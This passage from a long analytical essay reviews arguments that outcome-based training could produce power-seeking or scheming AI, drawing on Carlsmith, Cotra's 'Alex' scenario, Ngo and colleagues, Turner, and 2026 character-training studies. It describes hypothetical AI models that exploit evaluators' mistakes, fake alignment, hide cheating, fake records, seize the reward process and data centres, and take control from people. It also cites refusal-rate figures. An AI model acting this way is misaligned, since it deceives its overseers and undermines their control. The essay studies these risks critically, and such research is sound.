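Garfinkel also had a more basic objection to the word "objectives". In the Open Philanthropy review, he described a couch potato who thinks about going to the gym but decides to stay in and play video games. This person plans and understands what power is, but doesn't try to get it. If building a system like this means giving it the right set of objectives, the task sounds like strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object and hoping that their thrusts cancel out. Real couch potatoes don't seem to depend on such a balance. Garfinkel preferred to talk about a system's behaviour and the processes that shape it.

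Carlsmith replied that a couch potato would generally do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, so one should ask what he would do if other kinds of power became as easy to get. He added that the real challenge is to build a couch potato that also beats people at science, engineering and strategy. But he conceded that some excellent scientists are rather like couch potatoes, and that it isn't hard to imagine making them better at science without making them much more interested in power. This concession matters more than the reply, because the jumping jacks example shows only that unambitious people accept power when getting it takes almost no effort, not that training a system to be better at science would make it more ambitious.

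Garfinkel also objected that no single system needs to do all the planning. Thousands of people and programs developed the International Space Station, each handling a part. If AI engineering works the same way, serious misalignment might have more to do with how people connect the systems than with how they train each one. Problems with proxies and search would then be less relevant, and keeping people involved would be more promising.

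Carlsmith's definition already allows for a combination of systems to plan toward a goal that no single one of them has. He imagines an automated chief executive made of four systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on the company's long-term earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would call them legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the chosen plan into tasks. None of the four need be trying to raise earnings, but the four together plan to do so. He told Garfinkel that he too would be more optimistic if power-seeking appeared only in such combinations, but he doubted whether people could get far by assembling parts they understand. If people need machine learning for basic skills, he thought, much of the useful thinking probably happens inside the trained parts.

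Which of them is right makes a large difference to the argument about training. In the automated company, the long-term aim comes from an arrangement of parts that people designed and can inspect, so training did not have to produce that aim in any one part. A single network trained to run the whole company has no such arrangement to inspect. Teams of AI agents can fall between the two cases, because members that are copies of the same model all have whatever objectives training gave that model.

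### Whether multiplying lowers the total

Reviewers of the report published vastly different estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe. Thorstad's probabilities multiplied to 0.00002%, partly because he gave premise 3 only 0.1%. Soares's estimate was at least 77%. He used a shorter version of the argument from the report's appendix, which has three premises: APS systems become feasible, safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and deployed unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these premises 65%, 35% and 20%, while Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%.

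Soares also thought the method pushed Carlsmith's total down, a problem known as the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the product. Someone who never goes above 90% can reach at most 73% with three premises and 53% with six. Carlsmith had raised this problem himself, along with two others. If the earlier premises came true, the later ones would become more likely, and forecasters may not fully account for this. Catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, for example if somebody builds an APS system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore called his estimate a lower bound.

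In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith defended splitting the argument into premises. He said that leaving a claim whole is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to be true at once. His three-premise version also came to about 5%, but he admitted that this was a weak check because he was already used to the longer version.

There is some outside evidence of the bias. By May 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, had assessed the same six premises. Their median probability for the whole argument was 1%, but multiplying their medians for the separate premises gives only 0.2%. The first figure is higher, as we would expect if the objection is right, though a product of medians needn't match the median of the forecasters' own overall estimates.

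Carlsmith and Soares both multiplied probabilities, so their estimates differed because they disagreed about the premises. Only part of that disagreement was about training. Soares thought alignment would be too hard to finish between somebody first having a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one, even if it wasn't exceptionally hard. He also expected governments and companies to handle that period badly.

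The superforecasters changed Carlsmith's view only somewhat, and he didn't return to his earlier estimate of 5%. A 2025 version of the report still bases its argument on the same three properties. His research focus changed more. In *Scheming AIs*, he examined whether training gives a model goals that extend past the end of the episode, a question the 2021 report had left open.

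## Cotra's 2022 warning about training without countermeasures

Carlsmith suggested in a single sentence that long training processes would give AI systems long-term objectives. A year later, Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Karnofsky, based her whole argument on the training method. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) follows an imaginary model from its first training data to a revolt against its makers. (Transformative AI means AI that sets off explosive progress in science and technology.) Cotra thought AI was more likely than not to take control from people if companies scaled up the simplest method they had and took only obvious precautions. She put the overall chance of catastrophe lower, at something like 25%.

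### The simplest method and three assumptions

Cotra calls the method human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT). Developers train one powerful network on many hard tasks at once, such as programming, forecasting, writing novels and playing games, using RL on human ratings and other measures of performance. Code might earn reward for running fast, having no bugs and looking tidy to a reviewer. Business advice might earn reward partly for sounding sensible and partly for what happened when people followed it. HFDT therefore rewards both results and people's opinions of the work. Developers were already using every part of this method in 2022, so a company would need no new ideas to carry it out, only a larger network, harder tasks and many paid evaluators.

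Cotra makes three assumptions:

- Racing forward: companies train the most powerful models they can, and don't stop before the models could defeat humanity.
- HFDT scales far: with bigger models and harder tasks, the method produces models that can advance science and technology by themselves.
- Naive safety effort: companies work hard on everyday safety, but take only the most basic steps against a takeover.

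Cotra thought the second of her three assumptions was plausible. She adopted the other two to see what would happen without special precautions, and said she wasn't predicting either. The first two assumptions cover the parts of the argument about demand and planning, since a company that wants world-changing research will keep adding tasks that require long and creative plans. The parts about goals, misfit and power then have to come from the training itself.

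### How Alex learns

In the story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do everything a scientist can do at a desk. Alex sees a computer screen and presses keys. It first learns to predict what comes next in text and video, then to imitate what a person would do at the same screen, so that it no longer types at random. The final stage is RL, where some episodes could run for millions of steps. In one of these, Alex might notice an odd phenomenon, run experiments to explain it and write the paper. In Cotra's sketch, Alex starts each episode with an empty memory store, so only its weights carry over to the next.

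Magma also trains Alex to behave well. Evaluators punish lies and illegal plans, and they may give less reward for winning a game by cheating than for losing it honestly. When they find a bad habit, they add situations that tempt Alex into it, punish it when it occurs, and then check that it has gone in new situations. Cotra expects this to remove all the bad behaviour that evaluators can understand and test for.

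Meanwhile Alex acquires situational awareness, which means it knows that it is a model, how Magma trains it and who judges it. Cotra describes a scale that runs from video game characters, which show no sign of knowing about a world outside the game, through laboratory mice and pet dogs to schoolchildren. She places Alex beyond all of these, at least level with a student who knows how a professor's politics affect grades. Alex can get there without any brilliant insight, because it can learn what evaluators like from its feedback, it can read about machine learning, and its work includes designing reward signals for models much like itself. Keeping all this from Alex would remove much of its value to Magma.

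### The training game

Cotra argues that a model like Alex gets the most reward by "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the people in charge and knowingly going against their wishes whenever that earns more reward. She imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward for keeping quiet. Modern evaluators surely have mistaken beliefs too. They also notice some things more than others, so Alex might visibly improve a supply chain's daily efficiency while leaving it more exposed to a rare shortage in ways they can't see.

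Suppose Alex does ten tasks, each worth 1 point if the evaluators approve and 0 if they don't. The evaluators judge eight correctly. On the ninth, they believe a false theory about why sales fell. On the tenth, they prefer a smooth report that leaves out a serious risk.

| Evaluators' mistakes | Always honest | Training game |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 8 | 10 |
| One, after an expert corrects the sales theory | 9 | 10 |
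| None | 10 | 10 |

Honesty never gets more reward than playing the training game, because a model playing the game can give the honest answer whenever that answer gets the most reward. This argument assumes the model plays perfectly, but a real Alex might misread its evaluators. Gwern's proof that agents are at least as good as tools has the same form and a similar weakness.

Magma could exploit this by setting traps, in which evaluators pretend to believe something false. Suppose that in a trap Alex gains 1 point for telling the truth and loses 4 for a flattering lie. Compared with honesty, lying then scores 5 points less if the mistake is a trap and 1 point more if the mistake is real. Alex does better on average by lying only if it is more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure that the mistake is real. Enough traps would make Alex honest most of the time, but Cotra expects Alex to find opportunities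 that no person could have planted, such as a security flaw it can recognise only because of its own discoveries about hardware.

Cotra reaches similar conclusions about other simple precautions. If Magma hires wiser evaluators, Alex still has to impress them to earn reward. Asking Alex to explain its answers works well in mathematics, where a proof is easy to check, but less well in economics, where a persuasive argument can easily be wrong. Training on more varied tasks might even make matters worse, because no fixed habit would suit all of them and Alex would do better to work out each time how to get the most reward. In his companion essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines a panel that examines one answer in every hundred more closely, and objects that this trains the model to satisfy the panel.

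A model can earn more reward by exploiting its evaluators' mistakes wherever it can recognise them, but this doesn't show how much the difference matters. Cotra points out that students, advertisers and politicians do similar things all the time, and that this alone isn't an existential threat. It's also uncertain whether training would push a model to earn the last bit of reward. One commenter argued that a model which had already learned to please people would earn nearly all the available reward, so it would face little pressure to change. Cotra answered that Alex, her hypothetical model, could do slightly better in basically every complex task by thinking about the reward, so the pressure would be continuous. The commenter found this "pretty convincing".

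### What changes at deployment

Magma then releases perhaps millions of copies of Alex, connects them to the internet and keeps training them on the results of their work. The copies design better chips and better AI, which leads to more numerous and more capable copies. Before long, Cotra writes, Magma's researchers are like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened until 2022. They can no longer judge individual decisions, so they base rewards on crude signs such as rising profits.

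What Alex does next depends on what it wants. If it wants reward, it would gain by taking control of the reward process, because people will never give it the maximum every time. They make mistakes, and training can't improve a model that always gets full marks. "Reward" could mean several things to Alex. If it wants a high number recorded in a data centre, it can seize the data centre. If it wants people to enter high numbers, it can threaten them. If it wants them to believe it is doing well, it can show them fake records.

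Alex might instead have a mixture of other desires left over from training, just as people want money and company rather than descendants. Cotra compares the copies of Alex to an advanced alien species whose rulers can reward it, punish it and alter its psychology. She argues that the aliens would probably get more of whatever they wanted if they were free.

Magma, the company in Cotra's scenario, might catch and punish an early attempt at revolt by its model, Alex. Cotra thinks this would teach Alex to be patient, because Magma can use training to punish failed attempts but not a successful coup.

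Alexander Turner, who had worked on the theorems about reward functions, asked in the comments why Alex should come to value reward for its own sake. Cotra replied that she was agnostic about that. Her claim was about behaviour: training would favour the strategy of working out how to get the most reward. This answer is reasonable for the laboratory, where the strategy serves Alex whatever its goals are. It is less helpful after deployment, when people lose control and Alex's actions depend on its actual goals.

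Both branches lead to a takeover only if Alex's goals are large or lasting. One commenter suggested that Alex could secure its reward by controlling the data centre or Magma, which would be much easier than controlling humanity. In Cotra's story, Alex defends the data centre against people who want it back, so it must care what happens to its reward afterwards. The alien comparison also assumes large or lasting goals, because freedom is of little use to a system that wants only to finish its current task. Karnofsky accepts on Cold Takes that an AI that wanted only to sit in a chair for five minutes would have no use for controlling the world, but he doesn't expect training on ambitious tasks to produce aims so easily satisfied.

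### From one episode to lasting control

The argument is weakest where it moves from reward within an episode to lasting control. Magma's algorithm adds up reward only to the end of the current episode, yet Cotra imagines Alex seizing power to keep its rewards high indefinitely. Peter McCluskey objected in the comments that near-term concerns are probably easier to train than distant ones, and that a company in a hurry would prefer training it could finish quickly. He therefore expected Alex to be more short-sighted than the people running Magma.

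Cotra replied that companies would edit rewards after giving them. Suppose Alex gives some business advice in January and gets 8 points. In June Magma discovers that the advice lost money, changes the 8 to −5 and trains Alex on the new score. If Magma does this often, training strengthens whatever makes the final corrected score high. Cotra thought companies would do this routinely because it makes a model better at long-range planning.

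Carl Shulman added that editing would make even short tasks less safe. A model that finished its work in an hour would still have a stake in who later controlled the records. For instance, AIs that seized power might lower the scores of those that hadn't helped. McCluskey accepted that a model that typically cared about outcomes months away would be somewhat close to a major danger.

Editing scores lengthens the episode, in the stricter sense used in *Scheming AIs*, because training now pushes the model to care about results up to the last correction. How far ahead the model has to look therefore depends partly on when the company stops changing its records. There is no such pressure if a program checks a maths answer and sets the final score at once, but if Magma makes corrections for up to a year, the pressure covers that year. For Alex to want permanent control, it would have to care about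 the score on record at any later date, not just the score that training finally used. That could happen, since the two were always the same during training, but a goal that stopped at the last correction would fit the training just as well.

A footnote in *Without specific countermeasures* describes another possible model, one that wants to discover all the secrets of the universe. It would also aim for high final scores, because good scores make developers more likely to build future models like it. This could explain how an ambitious goal survives training, but not where the goal comes from. Carlsmith's description of a system that behaves well in order to be deployed doesn't explain the goal's origin either.

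Karnofsky attempts an explanation in a footnote on Cold Takes. He imagines an AI that secretly aims to double its computing power. It works well for people until it gets the chance to do so, but afterward it has no further reason to be useful, so people modify or replace it. After many rounds of this, the AIs still in use are those whose aims are very hard to achieve, and eventually one has an aim that requires controlling the world.

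This selection would occur among AIs that do good work only as a means to something else. But people would also keep an AI that simply wants to do each new task well, because it would always have a reason to work. Karnofsky found his section on why the aims would be dangerous reasonably convincing, but less so than the rest of his essay.

### Benevolence, morality and honesty

Cotra thinks Alex is more likely to want to help people than to have a random goal such as making paperclips, because a drive to help would have earned reward early in training. But if Alex acted on that drive straightforwardly, it would lose reward whenever the evaluators were wrong. To keep its benevolent goal through training, it would have to deceive them in those cases, as a reward-seeker would. Curiosity or a drive to finish tasks quickly would also have earned reward early on and could lead to the same behaviour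 later. She sees no reason to expect Alex to end up with benevolence in particular.

This argument shares some of the weakness of counting reward functions, since goals that fit the training equally well needn't be equally likely to result from it. White lies are also weak evidence about deeper motives. A doctor who softens bad news to keep a patient's good opinion may still care deeply about the patient's recovery.

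Cotra also considers the objection that an AI willing to steal or kill to get what it wants may be rare, since most ambitious people have moral limits that stop them from doing so. She replies that Alex's situation is different, because people living under the near-absolute control of a group that didn't share their values wouldn't need to be psychopaths to rise up. She compares an AI that left people in charge to someone with Stockholm syndrome. But captives rebel because captivity keeps them from things they want, and the argument has to show that human control would do the same to Alex.

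Some people had told Cotra that training might favor honesty because it is simpler than lying, which requires maintaining one set of beliefs and presenting another. In an appendix, she grants that this could matter if honesty earned almost as much reward as deception, but she expects the difference in reward to be significant. She also notes that undercover agents manage to lie when their lives depend on it. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky questions whether honesty is simpler at all, because "tell the truth" is vague when a question involves values and judgment, and "say what gets a good rating" may be easier to learn.

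Another hope is that evaluators would catch Alex's first clumsy attempts at cheating and that it might come to dislike cheating as a result, just as children who learn not to steal usually still refrain as adults, even when they could get away with it. Cotra doubts that this dislike would survive steady rewards for deceit. She adds that Alex has already read a great deal about RL by this point and isn't much like a child. A commenter described how Alex might never get caught, because it could consider lying at each stage but hold off until it judged itself good enough to succeed. The commenter noted that this scenario assumes Alex is already trying to get reward.

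Cotra described the kind of experiment that would change her mind. Researchers would take a model that can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will go to purple ones instead. If such predictions were often right, she would believe that people understood where training falls short of maximising reward. She thought the models of 2022 were too limited to test her main claim, and compared using them to aliens experimenting on mice to find out whether an approaching ship full of humans will conquer them.

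### Rewarding steps instead of results

One of the stronger measures Cotra lists is to tell evaluators to reward honest procedures rather than good results. Ought had made the case for this a few months earlier, using the James Webb Space Telescope as an example. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Ought wanted to build AI the same way, by dividing long tasks into short ones that people understand and training each component for its own role. A component trained this way gets no reward for making the final result look better than it is.

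Ought also saw why developers might not stick to this approach. They can nearly always raise a given score by training every component to improve the whole system's results. The components then stop performing the functions they are named for. Systems trained end to end had already replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language.

School mathematics offers some evidence that the choice matters. When Uesato and colleagues used RL on final answers, in a model that hadn't trained on human-written solutions, at best 12.4% of the solutions with a right answer contained a faulty step. Their best process-based method gave 3.8%. RL on the scores of a second network, trained to predict at each step whether the final answer would be right, gave 5.5%. The likely ranges for all three figures overlap. Surprisingly, the second network's predictions agreed more closely with people's judgments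 of the steps than with whether the final answers were right. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* also reports that a reward model trained on individual steps was much more reliable than one trained on final answers, but adds that nobody knew how far this would hold outside mathematics.

People can check the steps in school mathematics, so these experiments don't test the situation that worries Cotra, where evaluators can't reliably judge the steps. If evaluators believe a false theory about sales, for example, they'll reward a step that repeats it. Process-based training helps with a different problem, because it stops rewarding a step for a trick that improves the result later.

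MONA, the method that stopped Farquhar and colleagues' coding model from writing trivially easy tests, applies this idea to RL. MONA is short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". The optimisation is myopic in that each step earns reward only for itself, but the overseer who approves the step considers where it is likely to lead.

Suppose Alex asks for access to the activity logs in its first step and alters them in its ninth to hide a mistake. Ordinary RL gives the first step part of the credit for the reward that the alteration brings. Under MONA, the reward for the request depends only on how the overseer judges it at the time, so training doesn't reinforce schemes whose early steps look pointless or suspicious.

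MONA's drawback is that training can't use later success to reinforce a brilliant plan that the overseer fails to appreciate, and such plans are a large part of what a company racing forward wants. MONA is also incompatible with Cotra's retroactive editing, because if Magma corrects the score for a step after seeing its results, it is again training on outcomes.

### Training character

Developers have also tried to give models good motives directly. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several kinds of training on older Claude models. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, it almost completely stopped misbehaving in a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. When they trained a model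 on cases resembling the test, its score on that test rose, but its results in separate audits didn't improve.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tried a similar idea at OpenAI using RL. They wrote down fifteen traits, such as honesty, caution and openness to correction, and had a language model invent difficult conversations that called for them. These conversations made up 5% of one model's RL data, and the rest was standard. A second model was trained for the same amount on standard data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other people had designed or that OpenAI already used, and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher.

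The good behaviour also carried over between subjects. When all the special conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test of cheating in impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 (higher is better), which still left much room for improvement. In another run, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. They found no significant improvement, so the earlier gains came from rewarding the traits.

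Some of the improvement came from the trained model refusing more requests in the alignment tests, 23.9% compared with 13.2% for the other model. But when the researchers counted only requests that neither model had refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

This is good evidence that RL can spread good behaviour well beyond the training tasks. It doesn't refute Cotra, who had expected safety training to carry over from one test to another. She wrote that a model that had learned what evaluators look for would show the same pattern, so optimists and pessimists could cite the same results for years. Jagadeesh and colleagues partly addressed this by using prompts from real use, which a model is less likely to recognise as a test. The trained model did better on 14 of 16 such tests, though the average gain was only 3.6 points. That makes it less likely that the improvement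 was just a response to artificial tests, but all the prompts came from a world where people can correct the model.

Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment without the controlled comparisons of the OpenAI paper. But many failures can remain when the average improves, and the training that helped on its own test but not in audits fits Lindsey's description.

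The failures matter more to Cotra's argument than the average does, because Alex could behave well in every setting that Magma can test and still seize power in one that Magma can't safely recreate.

### The assumptions in 2026

Cotra's "racing forward" assumption still describes practice fairly well, since companies continue to compete to train the most capable models. The assumption that HFDT scales far has also held up well. Developers now use RL on a wide range of tasks to produce agents that work for long stretches, although computer programs supply much more of the reward than Cotra's emphasis on human feedback suggests. Companies have released a series of gradually stronger models instead of keeping one in a laboratory and then deploying it everywhere, as in Cotra's scenario. Cotra had expected this and used a single model for simplicity.

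Of Cotra's assumptions, the naive safety effort fits current practice worst. OpenAI and Anthropic now study how training shapes motives, and they test for both deception and everyday faults. Still, Cotra warned that the assumption could become true in effect if the least careful developers moved ahead of the rest. By October 2025, when Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, interviewed her, companies were planning to address the risks of very fast AI progress by redirecting AI labour to safety and security, but none had committed to redirecting a particular share of it.

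## The deep-learning version of Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, and objections from how networks learn

Cotra told the story of an imaginary model and cited few machine-learning experiments. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo and colleagues tried to support much the same worry with published research on neural networks. Ngo, who had argued against Yudkowsky in 2021, posted the first version in August 2022, and ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, published a later version in 2024.

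Ngo, Chan and Mindermann imagine a company that pretrains one large network and then uses RL from human feedback to train it on a wide range of computer tasks, until it can do research or run a company as well as people can. They expect the model to exploit its supervisors' mistakes, to acquire unintended goals that carry over to situations outside its training, and to seek power to achieve those goals. They largely assume the demand step, so most of the paper is about the other four steps.

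### From reward hacking to unintended goals

Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting a gap between what the reward measures and what the designers want. A model rewarded for trading profits might manipulate the market, and one rewarded for new scientific findings might falsify data. A model with situational awareness can choose to do this only when it predicts that supervisors won't notice. Ngo and colleagues asked GPT-3 when people first landed on the Moon, and told it that a conspiracy theorist would score the answer. It chose "People never actually landed on the Moon". Ngo and colleagues don't claim that GPT-3 was situationally aware, since its answers usually failed under detailed questioning.

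Much of this restates Cotra's training game in more technical language, but Ngo and colleagues also explain how reward hacking could change a model's goals. If supervisors make the same kind of mistake on many tasks, training keeps strengthening whatever exploits it, and the model may learn to aim at convincing people instead of telling them the truth. A model that often thinks about how supervisors record its reward may learn to aim at getting a high reward recorded. Unintended goals could also arise even when every reward is correct, because many real tasks go better with more money or computing power, and a model may learn to want resources for their own sake.

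That would make the argument much shorter, because such a model would have a reason to seek power without any further goal. But the model could learn to secure only what a task requires and then stop.

### Right skills, wrong goal

The clearest experiments on the misfit step concern goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct, because the agent earned it only by getting the coin. But running to the right had always led to the coin in training, and the agent had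 learned to run right.

Ngo and colleagues use a different example, in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed a key for each one. There were fewer keys than boxes in training, so every key was worth picking up. When the researchers later supplied more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for, which is a small-scale case of a system pursuing a resource for its own sake.

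Making a system more capable doesn't necessarily correct its goal. Suppose an agent playing a video game plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that predicts the reward each result will bring. If the reward predictor wrongly gives the end of the level a high score, better predictions about running and jumping will only get the agent there faster.

The CoinRun mistake was easy to fix, though. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training levels, the agent largely learned to go for the coin. This worked because they knew which two goals the original levels failed to distinguish, and could build levels where those goals led to different behaviour. Like the AI that drove in circles in the boat race, the agent is evidence that training can produce the wrong goal, but not that it can produce an ambitious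 one.

### Broadly-scoped goals

Ngo and colleagues say a network has a goal only if it represents outcomes it could influence and predicts which plans would lead to them. It must also consistently use those predictions to choose actions that lead to the outcomes it favours. A Pong player that only repeats what worked does not meet this definition. They called how far existing networks plan in this way "an important open question".

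Ngo, Chan and Mindermann call a goal broadly scoped if it applies in a wide range of contexts. The goal is even broader if it also applies where the model could achieve it to an extreme extent, or where the model has only a small chance of affecting the outcome.

One reason to expect such goals is that a model that does well on unfamiliar tasks must have learned general concepts, and its goals will probably involve those concepts too. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. A more advanced model might follow instructions that call for longer or more ambitious work than anything in its training. Similarly, people evolved to want the approval of those around them, and some now seek it from millions of strangers or future generations.

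Simplicity may have the same effect. "Follow instructions" has fewer restrictions than "follow instructions in English", so it may be easier for a network to represent.

Developers might also produce broad goals directly, by training models to do original research, run organisations or outcompete rivals. The goals could then be broad without generalising beyond the training tasks. Ngo and colleagues note that this could be impractical because a half-trained system might do real damage, but developers could start by training models on records of how people do such work.

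Two further reasons appear in an endnote. The first is that a model's outputs can change the world that its later training data comes from. For example, changing its supervisors' beliefs in one episode can affect its reward in the next, so training may favour effects that outlast an episode. The second, from Yudkowsky, is that an agent that is almost certain it has achieved its goal can still make ever larger plans to become more certain, as in Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips.

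Direct training on ambitious work is the most convincing of these reasons, because it requires the fewest assumptions about how networks generalise. The InstructGPT example is much weaker, because it shows that a goal applies widely without showing that it is ambitious. "Follow instructions" applies in every context, so it is broadly scoped by definition, but an instruction to translate a menu requires changing almost nothing in the world.

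Ngo and colleagues also argue that training could preserve a harmful long-term goal while removing a short-term one. Suppose three models start training with different goals:

| What the model wants | What it does in training | What training does to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| To help with each task | Helps | Keeps it |
| As much computing power as possible today | Grabs computing power and loses reward | Weakens it |
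| As much computing power as possible in the long run | Helps, so that people will deploy it unchanged | Keeps it |

The last model is deceptively aligned, meaning it behaves well only because this serves some other goal. Once people deploy it and it no longer needs their approval, it can pursue computing power openly. As in Cotra's version, this explains how such a goal could survive training but not where it comes from.

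Ngo and colleagues made this part of their argument more cautious before publication. In the first version, Ngo predicted that advanced AI would extend its goals to much larger scales than those in its training, and saw little reason to expect them to stay small. In the published version, they write that broad goals "may still appear" even if models generalise less far than people do. They give reasons for this, then assume that capable models will have some such goals.

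In the first version, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann also argued at some length that obedience and honesty probably wouldn't hold up at larger scales, because a clever enough AI would find ways around them. In an endnote to the published version, they allow that "with luck" a model might learn good goals that prevent serious misbehaviour, though they then give the same reason for doubt. They didn't weaken every claim, and still write in the published introduction that advanced AI trained with human feedback "will likely learn" to plan towards misaligned goals.

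### Reward as a cause of habits

Turner questioned whether reward becomes a goal at all, as he also did in his comments to Cotra. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward shapes a model's habits of thought without necessarily becoming something the model wants. One of the simplest RL algorithms shows what he means. After an action *a* in a situation *s*, it changes the network's weights θ by

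Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network gives to the action, and ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that probability fastest. R is the reward and α is a small constant. The reward only scales the change, reversing it if the reward is negative. Nothing in the formula gives the network the reward as an input or makes reward the network's goal.

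Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot has been processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens habits like grabbing any rubbish it sees. If it never thought about the button, training could not strengthen such thoughts. Later it may learn what the button does, but by then it wants rubbish put away. If the robot pressed the button itself, no rubbish would be put away, and it would be trained to press buttons instead.

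A natural reply is that training selects for high reward, so it should eventually produce a model that wants reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a model earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also favours models that seek red objects. Evolution likewise selected for leaving descendants, but people want many other things.

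This is a good argument against treating reward as the goal by definition, but it leaves open which goals training will produce. Turner granted that training on many kinds of task might favour thoughts about reward, since these could help with both mazes and sonnets, while a habit specific to mazes helps only with mazes. He also wrote that he hadn't analysed what happens when RL starts from a pretrained language model. Pretraining includes text about reward, so such a model may already have thoughts about reward that RL can strengthen. Turner later accepted this point and said he considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022.

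His argument doesn't rule out power-seeking. In a footnote, he quotes Quintin Pope's remark that the robot would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. How strong that reason is depends on how far the robot's goal extends, as with Russell's coffee robot. So even without the premise that models want reward, someone still has to explain why their goals would extend beyond the task.

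### Caring about what comes after the episode

Carlsmith took up this question in *Scheming AIs*, published in November 2023. He uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training in order to gain power later, much like the deceptive alignment that Ngo and colleagues describe. A schemer must care about something beyond the episode, and Carlsmith describes two ways an AI could come to do so.

A model might develop a long-term goal before it understands its situation. Most goals don't obviously come with a time limit, so training might produce a long-term one by chance, as in the gold-coin example. When the model later learns how training works, it realises that behaving well now will help it get coins later.

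Alternatively, the model might acquire the long-term goal after it understands training, when many different long-term goals would give it a reason to earn high reward. If its current motives are imperfect, for example because it is a little lazy, changing them into almost any long-term goal could raise its reward, and that change might be easier for the training algorithm to make than repairing its existing motives. The goal would then succeed in training partly because it leads to scheming, so the goal wouldn't have to arise by chance first.

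Carlsmith also gives reasons against each route. While a model is still naive, developers can look for cases where pursuing a long-term goal lowers its reward. They might offer it one coin now or ten after the episode ends, and penalise it for waiting. This works less well once the model can recognise the test. But a schemer also has to work out why good behaviour serves its goal, and this extra reasoning might make it perform worse than a model that simply wants to do the task.

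Scheming might also fail to advance a model's goals. If training keeps changing those goals however well the model behaves, behaving well now may only help a future model with different goals. The model in the last row of the table assumed that people would deploy it unchanged. If that is false, it has much less reason to cooperate.

Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming that developers use standard methods to train models that pursue goals, understand their situation and are sophisticated enough to scheme. The estimate concerns the models' motives, not whether a takeover would succeed. A 25% chance is alarming, but it is much too low to support the claim that training on outcomes normally produces schemers.

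### One goal or a new one each time

*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a long sceptical essay published online, shows how far the dispute had narrowed to the goals step. Its author accepts that companies will want AI agents, that these agents will plan around obstacles, and that they may well know they are in training, but doubts that training will give a model a stable set of goals that persist across episodes and concern what happens after an episode ends. The author calls having and acting on such goals "Consequentialist Planning", which requires much more than consequentialist reasoning.

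The author gives the example of an assistant whose user asks it to make sure they get to a meeting next Thursday. It sets reminders and plans several days ahead. In another episode, it investigates a scientific question. The assistant plans in both episodes, and the goal about Thursday outlasts the episode, but each goal comes from a separate request. In both, it follows the same rule, such as "do what the user asks, within certain standards", which doesn't favour any particular future.

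The disagreement turns on the order of two phrases:

- In every episode, there is some outcome that the model pursues.
- There is some outcome that the model pursues in every episode.

The first statement doesn't imply the second, just as everyone in an office having a birthday doesn't mean they all have the same birthday. The author argues that evidence of competent planning supports only the first, while stories like Cotra's depend on the second. For example, a model that schemes through training has to keep the same hidden aim from one task to the next.

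The author also disputes the claim that goals have no time limits by default. Winning a chess match and baking bread both have a natural end. A time limit looks like an added complication only to someone who already assumes that the basic goal has no limit. This is a serious problem for the simplicity argument but doesn't refute it, because nobody knows which goals are simple for a network to represent.

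Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett had given a more direct reason to expect lasting ambition, which is that training on ambitious tasks will probably leave a model with some ambitious motives because developers can't control motives precisely. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* answers that a model trained on a wide variety of tasks would often lose reward if it pursued the same fixed aim in all of them. For example, a model that wanted to build a business empire would do worse at summarising documents if it kept trying to use them for that purpose. This reply works when the aim interferes with the task, but not if the model can wait for a good opportunity to pursue it.

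Commenters raised two other problems. One commenter imagined a typo in a page of instructions that gives a single copy of a model a dangerous goal. That copy hacks into other computers and starts more copies with the same page, so the goal persists even though training never made it permanent. This could happen, but it requires a very capable model and an accident in its instructions, so it is a separate argument from one about what training on results normally produces.

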